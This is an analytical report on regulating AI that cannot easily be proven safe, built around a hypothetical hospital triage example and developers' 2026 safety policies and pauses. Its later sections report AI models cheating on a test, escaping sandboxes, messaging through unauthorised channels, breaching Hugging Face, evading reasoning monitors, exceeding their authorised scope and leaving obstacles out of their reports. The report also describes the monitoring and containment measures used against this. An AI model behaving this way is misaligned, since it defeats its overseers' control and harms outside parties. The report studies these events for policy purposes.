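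This is a good objection to a rule that bans systems merely for being opaque, but it has much less force against a rule that requires evidence of performance, because hospitals require that of nurses too. A nurse has to train, pass exams and work under supervision before she ranks patients alone. Hospitals also have long experience of how nurses go wrong. And a fault in a widely used model can affect many hospitals at once, while one nurse's bad habit affects only her own patients.

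Hospitals do not require nurses to show that they make at most one dangerous error in 10,000 cases. A regulator that requires this of software should be able to explain why the standards differ. One possible reason is scale, since a single product may triage more patients in a week than a nurse does in her career.

### Deciding which systems to refuse

Russell concedes that nobody can yet write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. Cohen likewise expects a ban to catch some harmless agents and doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary. Critics can reasonably ask how a regulator can refuse systems for being too complex if it cannot tell which ones are.

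Under Pouget's version, the regulator sets a safety requirement for a use, such as triage, and asks every provider for evidence that its product meets it. The regulator never needs to classify a product as complex, because a provider that understands its product will find the evidence easier to supply. The regulator does need to know what evidence is good enough, and without finished standards two regulators may disagree about that.

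A ban on building cannot work this way, because there is no finished system to examine. Legislators need a sign of danger that they can observe beforehand, and they usually choose the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, so it may soon stop singling out the most advanced systems.

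Osogami argues that much of an agent's ability to reason now comes from computation it performs while in use, which a limit on training does not cover. He would instead restrict how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest form of his rule, an agent may take T steps alone if people already know that runs of T − 1 steps carry very low risk.

The number of steps is easy to observe, but a regulator that applied the rule repeatedly would eventually permit runs of any length. The rule is therefore safe only if problems appear before they become catastrophic. Cohen and his colleagues worry about an agent that behaves well until it has enough freedom to act, and the rule would not stop such an agent in time.

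### The two triage tools under a restriction

Suppose the regulator requires any triage tool to rank no more than 15 of every 1,000 heart attack patients as non-urgent, and requires evidence that this will hold for future patients. In the earlier example, once everyone with chest pain saw a nurse immediately, product (a) missed 12 and product (b) missed 8.

Much of that evidence comes from the weights of product (a), but its provider still needs to test it on more than 1,000 records, because 12 errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate above 15 per 1,000. If a larger test goes badly, the regulator must refuse product (a) too, however simple it is.

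Product (b), the assistant, has the better score, but old records cannot rule out unforeseen failures. The regulator would therefore keep it off general sale and allow a supervised trial. If it passed, the hospital could buy the version tested in the trial. Until then, if the old records are a fair guide, the hospital would miss four more heart attacks in every thousand than it would with the assistant.

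The Cyber Security Centre's concern also applies to product (b), since a patient could type an instruction telling the assistant to rank him as urgent. The damage is limited if it can only propose a rank but much greater if it can also edit records or order drugs, so the regulator should forbid those functions first. The ban that Cohen and his colleagues propose would affect the hospital only if the underlying model belonged to the class of dangerous agents. The code of practice covers large-scale risks from that model, not errors in triage.

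The provider could also change the system, as Pouget suggested, and still keep the language model. The model could read the nurse's notes and fill in the twelve inputs for product (a), and the nurse could check the values before the scoring model ranked the patient. The nurse could then see a misread pulse on the screen. This would save the nurse some typing, but the hospital would lose whatever the assistant had learned from details that fit none of the twelve inputs.

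## The case for changing the requirement

Keeping product (b), the triage assistant, off general sale until it passes a trial may lead to deaths. Someone who finds that risk too high can argue that the requirement is at fault, not the product. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022) makes this kind of argument about the first draft of the AI Act. Patrick Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, had presented the argument to German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021, two weeks after the Commission published the draft.

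Glauner called the requirements for high-risk systems "unfulfillable", but he objected mostly to the administrative work. Providers would have to write technical documentation, register their systems in an EU database and report serious incidents. He compared these duties to those of running a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft. He concluded that they were disproportionate and would make it nearly impossible to develop or use safety-critical AI in the EU, including assistance systems in healthcare.

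The comparison undermines the word "unfulfillable", since companies do run nuclear plants and develop aircraft. Glauner's argument is closer to Pouget's when he complains that the draft never explained how a provider could establish safety when many machine learning methods have statistical uncertainty built in. But product (a), the scoring model, also makes errors, and the usual solution is to set a limit on how many are allowed.

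Both men thought the rules might keep much of AI out of high-risk uses. Pouget would accept that result, while Glauner took it as a sign that the rules were wrong. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can check the prediction yet. Glauner would have applied existing laws for each sector and added new ones only for uses those laws don't cover. Under his approach, a triage tool that counts as a medical device would still need clinical evidence, so the problem of proof would remain.

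### Four different changes

In Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Martin Ebers distinguishes four aims a regulator can have: to eliminate risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or to balance the reduction against its cost. He thinks the EU intended the AI Act to strike a balance but left out the analysis of benefits that this requires. (CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported his research.)

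Calls for a more proportionate rule can mean at least four things, which ask for different evidence and give the decision to different people.

| Change | What the provider must show | Who decides what is enough | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more risk | The error rate is below a looser limit | Legislators or the regulator | Tests, though fewer than before |
| Weigh risk against benefit | The system does more good than harm | The provider, then any outside assessor | Measurements of both benefits and harms |
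| Compare with what the system replaces | It does at least as well as the nurse or older tool | The regulator, who chooses the comparison | A trial, or both tested on the same records |
| Require good process | The company follows sound procedures and monitors its product | The provider judges the risk, and an auditor checks the procedures | Documents before sale, incident data afterwards |

Accepting more risk is the most transparent of these changes because everyone can see the new limit. It also reduces the testing needed to prove compliance, since a limit ten times looser requires only a tenth as many error-free cases. But it does not help if nobody can turn the requirement into a test.

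Weighing benefits is already part of EU medical device law, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act lets a provider defend an opaque system by pointing to its benefits. He would also consider what is lost by not using AI.

Benefits are often easier to measure than dangers. Ebers separates risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertainties that nobody can quantify and harms that nobody has thought of. Pouget's unforeseen failures belong to the last group. A provider that counts only what it has measured will leave these failures out, so the balance of benefits and dangers will look better than it is.

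Regulators can compare a new tool with existing practice instead of deciding in the abstract how much risk is acceptable. The Swedish breast-screening trial made this kind of comparison. However, the tool then only has to be about as good as what it replaces, which may be poor. There is also nothing to compare it with when it does a task that no hospital has a nurse do, such as questioning every waiting patient every ten minutes.

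Requiring providers only to follow a good process is the most radical change, because they would no longer have to prove any result before selling a system. Ebers argues that nobody can reliably assess the risks and benefits of a new technology in advance, so regulators must keep monitoring it and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to monitor systems after sale, but it justifies dropping prior proof only if early harm would be small, quick to detect and reversible.

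### An assistant that is better on average

The four changes can give different verdicts on the same product. Suppose the hospital now uses product (a) and wants to replace it with product (b). Of every 10,000 heart attack patients, 9,000 speak the local language well and 1,000 do not. Product (a) reads only twelve numbers, so it misses the same share of both groups. The assistant depends on what patients tell it. (The figures are invented, and they are the tools' true error rates, so sampling error plays no part.)

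| Heart attacks ranked as non-urgent | Product (a) | Product (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Among 9,000 who speak the language well | 108 | 45 |
| Among 1,000 who do not | 12 | 35 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The regulator in the earlier example allowed 15 misses per 1,000 patients. The assistant misses 8 per 1,000 overall but 35 per 1,000 in the smaller group, so it passes if the limit applies to all patients together and fails if it applies to each group. The regulator could approve the assistant by raising the limit to 35, but this would also allow a tool that missed 350 of the 10,000 patients, almost three times as many as product (a).

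A regulator that weighs benefits against risks would compare 63 fewer misses in the larger group with 23 more in the smaller one. The assistant passes if every miss counts equally, but fails if the regulator gives a miss in the smaller group more than about 2.7 times the weight, perhaps because those patients already get worse care. No experiment can determine that weight. Ebers warns that regulators who reason this way judge harm across society as a whole and can dismiss even immense harm to individuals.

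The comparison with product (a) has the same weakness. The assistant performs better overall but much worse in the smaller group, so the verdict depends on whether the regulator asks for separate results for each group.

Under a process requirement, the provider might pass by documenting the gap, warning hospitals and promising to watch for harm. If the provider had never noticed the gap, monitoring would have to reveal it. For an 80% chance of detecting the higher miss rate, the provider would need data on about 300 heart attack patients from the smaller group. By then, the assistant would have missed about seven more of them than product (a) would have. A hospital with 500 heart attacks a year would take six years to see 300 patients from that group. Twenty hospitals of that size that pooled their records would take less than four months, so a process rule should at least require pooling.

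Using both products works better than using either alone. If the hospital uses the assistant for patients who speak the language well and product (a) for the others, it misses only 57. A rule that requires only that the assistant do more good than harm, or beat the old tool, gives the provider no reason to look for this combination. The duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible does give it a reason, so regulators should keep that duty whichever test they apply to the remaining risk.

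### Objections to a looser rule

Process rules can create false confidence, because the paperwork looks much the same whether or not the product works. In *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards, and think this threatens both its substance and its legitimacy. A hospital that sees the CE mark may assume that a public authority decided how many missed heart attacks are tolerable, when the provider chose that number.

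Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object more generally to the idea of acceptable risk in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and that this account of trust is too simple. People may then trust a system more or less than it deserves. For example, an acceptable average error rate does not give a patient who speaks little of the local language good reason to trust the assistant with her chest pain. The objection applies to strict and loose limits alike, but loosening the limit makes the problem worse because more systems become acceptable without becoming more reliable.

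A requirement can also push companies to invent safeguards, but a limit set at what the industry can already do removes that pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a forum post by someone who helped the AI evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of safety policies for AI companies in 2023. According to the post, the first goal of these policies was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk.

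Supporters of changing the requirement usually argue that companies ignore a rule they cannot meet, or that regulators enforce it arbitrarily. Some evidence that companies ignore such rules comes from medical devices, where some consultants advised manufacturers to work around the EU's apparent ban on considering costs. Enforcement can be arbitrary because, if every company is breaking a rule, an official can choose which ones to punish.

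This is a good argument for changing a requirement that nobody can meet. But a company has a strong incentive to call an expensive requirement impossible, so a regulator should also ask for evidence that it can't be met. Even a rule that nobody can meet doesn't have to lead to arbitrary enforcement, because a regulator can apply it evenly by refusing every product that fails, as Pouget proposed. This is much easier before hospitals depend on the products.

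### A company that changed its own requirement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked through much of this argument about one of its own rules. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of that promise, shows how it worked. The company set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and tested its models against them. Anthropic bore the burden of proof, so if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and add the required safeguards. It wrote that the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet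 defined the safeguards for the most capable models.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
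- *Politics.* Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- *Safeguards beyond one company's reach.* Some of the strictest might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the missing safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

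In this report's terms, the biological threshold had become undemonstrable, and the highest level of security was unachievable for a company acting alone. Only the first problem has much to do with the complexity of neural networks, since the weights of a simple model would be just as hard to protect from a foreign intelligence service. It was also getting harder to judge whether models had reached other thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling out this ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

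The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It combines several of the changes described above. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models and explains whether their benefits justify those risks. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

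This test compares Anthropic with other developers rather than with a safe alternative, so it becomes easier to pass if Anthropic's rivals are more careless. A hospital that judged its triage tool against the worst one on sale would make the same mistake. Anthropic does promise to disclose when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, which at least keeps the comparison from obscuring the danger.

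Anthropic still commits to delaying models in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

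The change matters beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the EU had built on them. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

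Another concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades itself on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Softer goals can evidently produce useful work, but Anthropic chose this one partly because it thought it achievable, and it ran the comparison itself. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

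Anthropic has since held models back voluntarily, so giving up its binding commitment did not end its willingness to stop. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced this in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks so that technical staff could work on safety and security. But outsiders cannot count on a pause that the company is free to end, and Amodei himself called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

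### Liability and insurance in place of prior proof

Glauner listed liability among the subjects that the Commission's draft neglected. Lawmakers could go further and let providers sell a system without proving it safe, as long as they pay for the harm it causes. Providers, who know the most about their products, would then decide how much to spend on safety, and nobody would have to define "acceptable".

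This could work well in the triage example. Suppose the provider builds product (a)'s score into the assistant as an alternative and pays €500,000 for each missed heart attack. Among patients who speak little of the local language, misses would cost the provider an average of €17,500 per heart attack patient if it uses the assistant's own judgment and €6,000 if it uses the score. Switching to the score would save €11,500 per heart attack patient, so the provider has a strong reason to find the arrangement that misses only 57 heart attacks, even if no regulator tells it to.

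The incentive depends on patients getting compensation. A patient would have to learn that the software had ranked her wrongly, then show that earlier treatment would have helped and that the software was to blame rather than the nurse. A rejected job applicant may never suspect that software made an error. If one harmed patient in ten succeeded, the saving would fall to €1,150, and the provider would not switch if doing so cost €2,000 per patient. People who speak little of the local language are probably less likely to sue, so liability may give the least protection to the people most often harmed by the assistant's errors.

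The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier. It treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. But the directive generally excuses a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which might cover some of the unforeseen failures that worried Pouget. It also does not cover discrimination.

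Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to pay successful claims. An insurer with enough claims data can also demand safeguards and charge more for a dangerous product without understanding its neural network. Insurers have such data for Waymo's cars but not for a new triage assistant. Without a trial they would be guessing at the premium, so a careful insurer would want much the same trial as a careful regulator.

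Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and they are not independent if many hospitals rely on the same model. The insurer might have to pay all of them at once, and insurers cap what they pay for such events.

Liability deters companies much less when the potential harm is very large. A company with €1 billion in assets and insurance can lose only €1 billion, even if it causes €100 billion of damage. It would therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of that disaster as a cost of €1 million, when the expected damage is €100 million. Anthropic's policy covers weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more. No company could compensate the victims of such an attack, many of whom would be dead.

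## The case for accepting a slowdown

Under the third response, the requirement stays, and developers hold back the most capable systems as a class until someone can show that such systems meet it. Pouget came close to this when he wrote that avoiding risk may sometimes "require pumping the brakes".

A slowdown delays AI systems while keeping the safety requirements in force. Postponing the rules has almost the opposite effect, though people describe both as taking more time. When the EU moved its high-risk rules to December 2027, it delayed the requirements and let companies keep selling their systems.

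Rules about products also miss some dangers that a slowdown could address. A regulator who refuses a product blocks its sale, but a capable model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. This happened in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main role in an attack on another company.

A slowdown would also give the methods for checking AI systems a chance to catch up if capabilities grow faster than those methods. The Swedish breast-screening trial took almost five years to test one version of one network, while developers of language models replace their models every few months. AI also speeds up its own development. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

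### When waiting is worth it

A simple model shows what a delay has to achieve. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm it would do if so, and B the yearly benefit of a safe system. The developer can release the system now, or wait t years while researchers study it and then release it unless they find the danger. If the system is dangerous, the researchers discover this with probability d.

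| | Release now | Wait t years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system (chance p) | Harm H | Harm H, but only if research misses the danger (chance 1 − d) |
| Safe system (chance 1 − p) | Benefit B a year from today | Benefit B a year, starting t years later |

Waiting prevents the harm only if the system is dangerous and the research reveals it, which has probability p × d. On average, waiting therefore prevents harm of p × d × H. If the system is safe, waiting loses t years of benefit, an average loss of (1 − p) × B × t. Waiting is better when

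p × d × H > (1 − p) × B × t

The model assumes that a dangerous system brings no benefit, that the research never mistakenly finds a safe system dangerous, and that the harm is equally large whenever the system is released. The second assumption favors waiting, because a strict test often rejects safe systems, and people then lose all the later benefits as well as those of the first t years.

In the invented figures used earlier, a sound version of product (b), the triage assistant, catches 200 more heart attacks a year than product (a), and one with a hidden fault causes 2,000 extra misses. If the chance of the fault is 5%, a regulator who could only approve the assistant or refuse it for good would approve it, because 5% is below the break-even point of 9%. But if a four-month trial has an 80% chance of revealing the fault, waiting for it prevents an average of 80 missed heart attacks (0.05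 × 0.8 × 2,000) and leads to about 63 others (0.95 × 200 × ⅓), so the hospital should wait. If the same trial took six months, waiting would lead to 95 missed heart attacks, and the hospital should not wait.

A delay helps only if somebody uses it to learn something that could change the decision. If d is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, so waiting has no benefit. The hospital would miss 63 heart attacks on average and then buy the same assistant with the same 5% chance of a fault.

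In the model, a system is released unless bad news arrives, whereas Pouget's default was to refuse release. If nobody learns anything under Pouget's rule, the slowdown becomes a permanent ban. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should therefore explain what happens if the new methods are not developed.

### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model off the internet, and with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

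No human had directed the attack. The models were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The incident supports Pouget's premise about unanticipated failures. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the models escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The incident is weaker support for his claim that no known precaution helps much. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company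 later found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitor knowing what had happened, so the next unfamiliar failure may be harder to catch.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI requested it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The independent review therefore did not cover the warnings in May.

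### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. It cited the July incident and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

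| What the company held back | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed, with training cut off from the internet |
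| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September | Shelved; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | The stated period has passed |
| Anthropic's release of new advanced models and early training of the next | Announced in November | Six weeks from the announcement end in mid-December at the earliest |

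OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the restart on 28 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports the pause disclosed on 31 August.

None of OpenAI's pauses stopped all of its work. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the August measures as a targeted slowdown, not a development freeze. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the measures. The company built the model with its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

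The broadest pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

The clearest case of a company withholding its own model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed it would not release, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it told users what work it had done.

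### What OpenAI learned while it waited

These pauses are the best available evidence on d, the chance that a delay reveals something useful. They suggest that in a few weeks a developer can learn a lot about how to contain a model, but much less about whether the model itself is safe.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may still exist.

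The earlier pause was not enough. OpenAI spent part of August strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, but on 20 September a model got through one. OpenAI says it contained the incident, so its August work on monitoring may have helped.

Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

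The evidence about the models' behaviour is mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the finished product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Even if it didn't, zero failures in, say, 100 cases would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

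The next model gives more reason for doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. thezvi argues that equal scores on tests that are becoming less reliable mean OpenAI is losing ground. This seems right, though nobody knows how the model would have turned out without the pauses.

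### A safety case before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This rule would make waiting a routine part of training. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case like the one Waymo makes for its cars.

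*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as deployment. A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished car, because the trained system does not exist yet. Much of the argument therefore has to be about whether the developer could contain a model that turned out badly.

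OpenAI's guidelines reflect this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- *Training.* Developers remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They also track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because a model could then learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader.
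- *Containment.* Developers use unfinished versions of the model to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close the gaps.
- *Monitoring.* Software watches for unauthorised actions, calls a member of staff and can pause the run automatically. Developers keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". OpenAI builds such systems, and its view is close to Pouget's, but unlike Pouget it does not propose halting development until safety cases are that rigorous.

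By 18 November the proposal was partly in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says each stage of development requires a safety review. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations. No outside body has to accept a safety case before training continues.

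### A bar that the developer sets

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a system that falls below its own standard, but not that the standard was impossible to meet. OpenAI released a successor less than two months later, which suggests that either the new model was better or the standard had changed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model.

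The requirement that a model stay within its authorised scope only partly fits the categories used earlier. It is not wholly unspecifiable, because OpenAI can specify a test for it, and GPT-6 Astra passed one. Nobody has shown that it is unachievable. But as models get better at recognising tests, it may become undemonstrable for the models where it matters most.

The developers also chose when to stop. OpenAI did not pause when a team saw unauthorised internet access in May, but it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, so OpenAI was partly following an existing rule when it slowed down in August. The company deserves credit for that, but it both wrote the rule and decided when it applied.

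AI companies commonly set their own conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' published policies, which include such conditions. The EU's code of practice similarly lets signatories choose their own criteria for proceeding. The public can also depend on the developer to learn of a breach. In September, Fortune reported new evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

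### The dispute over pace

Several people who build these systems want a slowdown that does not depend on each company's judgement. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, asked the US government to pace AI development. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars were in place across the industry.

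Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside the companies would address one weakness of the July review, in which OpenAI chose which dates outsiders could examine.

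OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities, as Lehane (2026) set out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI's latest proposal goes further and would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not set the threshold or explain how to pass the check, so assessors could not yet apply it.

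Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

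Zuckerberg's example shows that someone can oppose a general slowdown and still delay a particular model. He and Pachocki disagree about whether it is enough for each company to make such decisions alone. Limits based on capability would bind the leading companies first, and if the limits stopped progress at the frontier for long, they would help slower companies catch up. These effects count against the suspicion that leading companies want rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

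### If rivals continue

The most common objection to a slowdown is that a company that waits only lets its rivals go ahead. In the waiting model, this objection is weaker than it sounds in one case and stronger in another.

Suppose there is a chance r that a rival immediately releases a system with the same benefits and dangers. If it does, the pause neither prevents the harm nor withholds the benefit. The expected harm prevented and the expected benefit withheld are therefore both multiplied by 1 − r, so if waiting was better for society before, it still is. But the company that pauses loses customers, so it has less reason to wait than society does. This is the usual justification for a rule that binds everyone.

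The objection is much stronger if the rival is less careful. Customers may then move to a more dangerous system than the one the first company held back, and the pause could do more harm than good. Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its safety policy. A shared rule would solve the problem only if it covered careless developers, including those in other countries, and nobody has agreed on such a rule.

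The events of 2026 suggest that an AI company can briefly pause training and remain competitive. OpenAI's pauses had lasted only weeks when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it claimed beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. The company was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reported. A two-year delay would be a much harder test.

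### What a delay costs

A slowdown also delays benefits, including for people who would use the systems for harmless purposes. Safeguards are expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays".

How much this matters depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 years of its benefits. (These figures are also invented.) By the inequality, a one-year delay is worthwhile if its chance of revealing the danger is above about 10%, while an 11-day delay needs a chance of only about 0.3%. A short pause can therefore be justified even if it is unlikely to reveal the danger, but a long one needs a serious research programme. A critic who puts the chance of disaster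 at one in a million would reject even the 11-day delay, and no experiment has settled what the chance really is.

Waiting can also make it harder to learn. Researchers may need the most capable models to discover how such models fail, and a company that stops building them would have none to study. In August, OpenAI took a middle course, holding back its largest training run while doing smaller runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved. This yields information with less risk, though the dangerous behaviour may appear only at the larger scale.

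A slowdown at the frontier would do the hospital little harm at first. The provider of product (b) can build its assistant on an existing language model, and if new models arrived less often, it would be under less pressure to replace that model halfway through a trial. But the provider could spend the extra months selling the assistant without a trial. It would run a trial only if a regulator required one or hospitals refused to buy the assistant without one.
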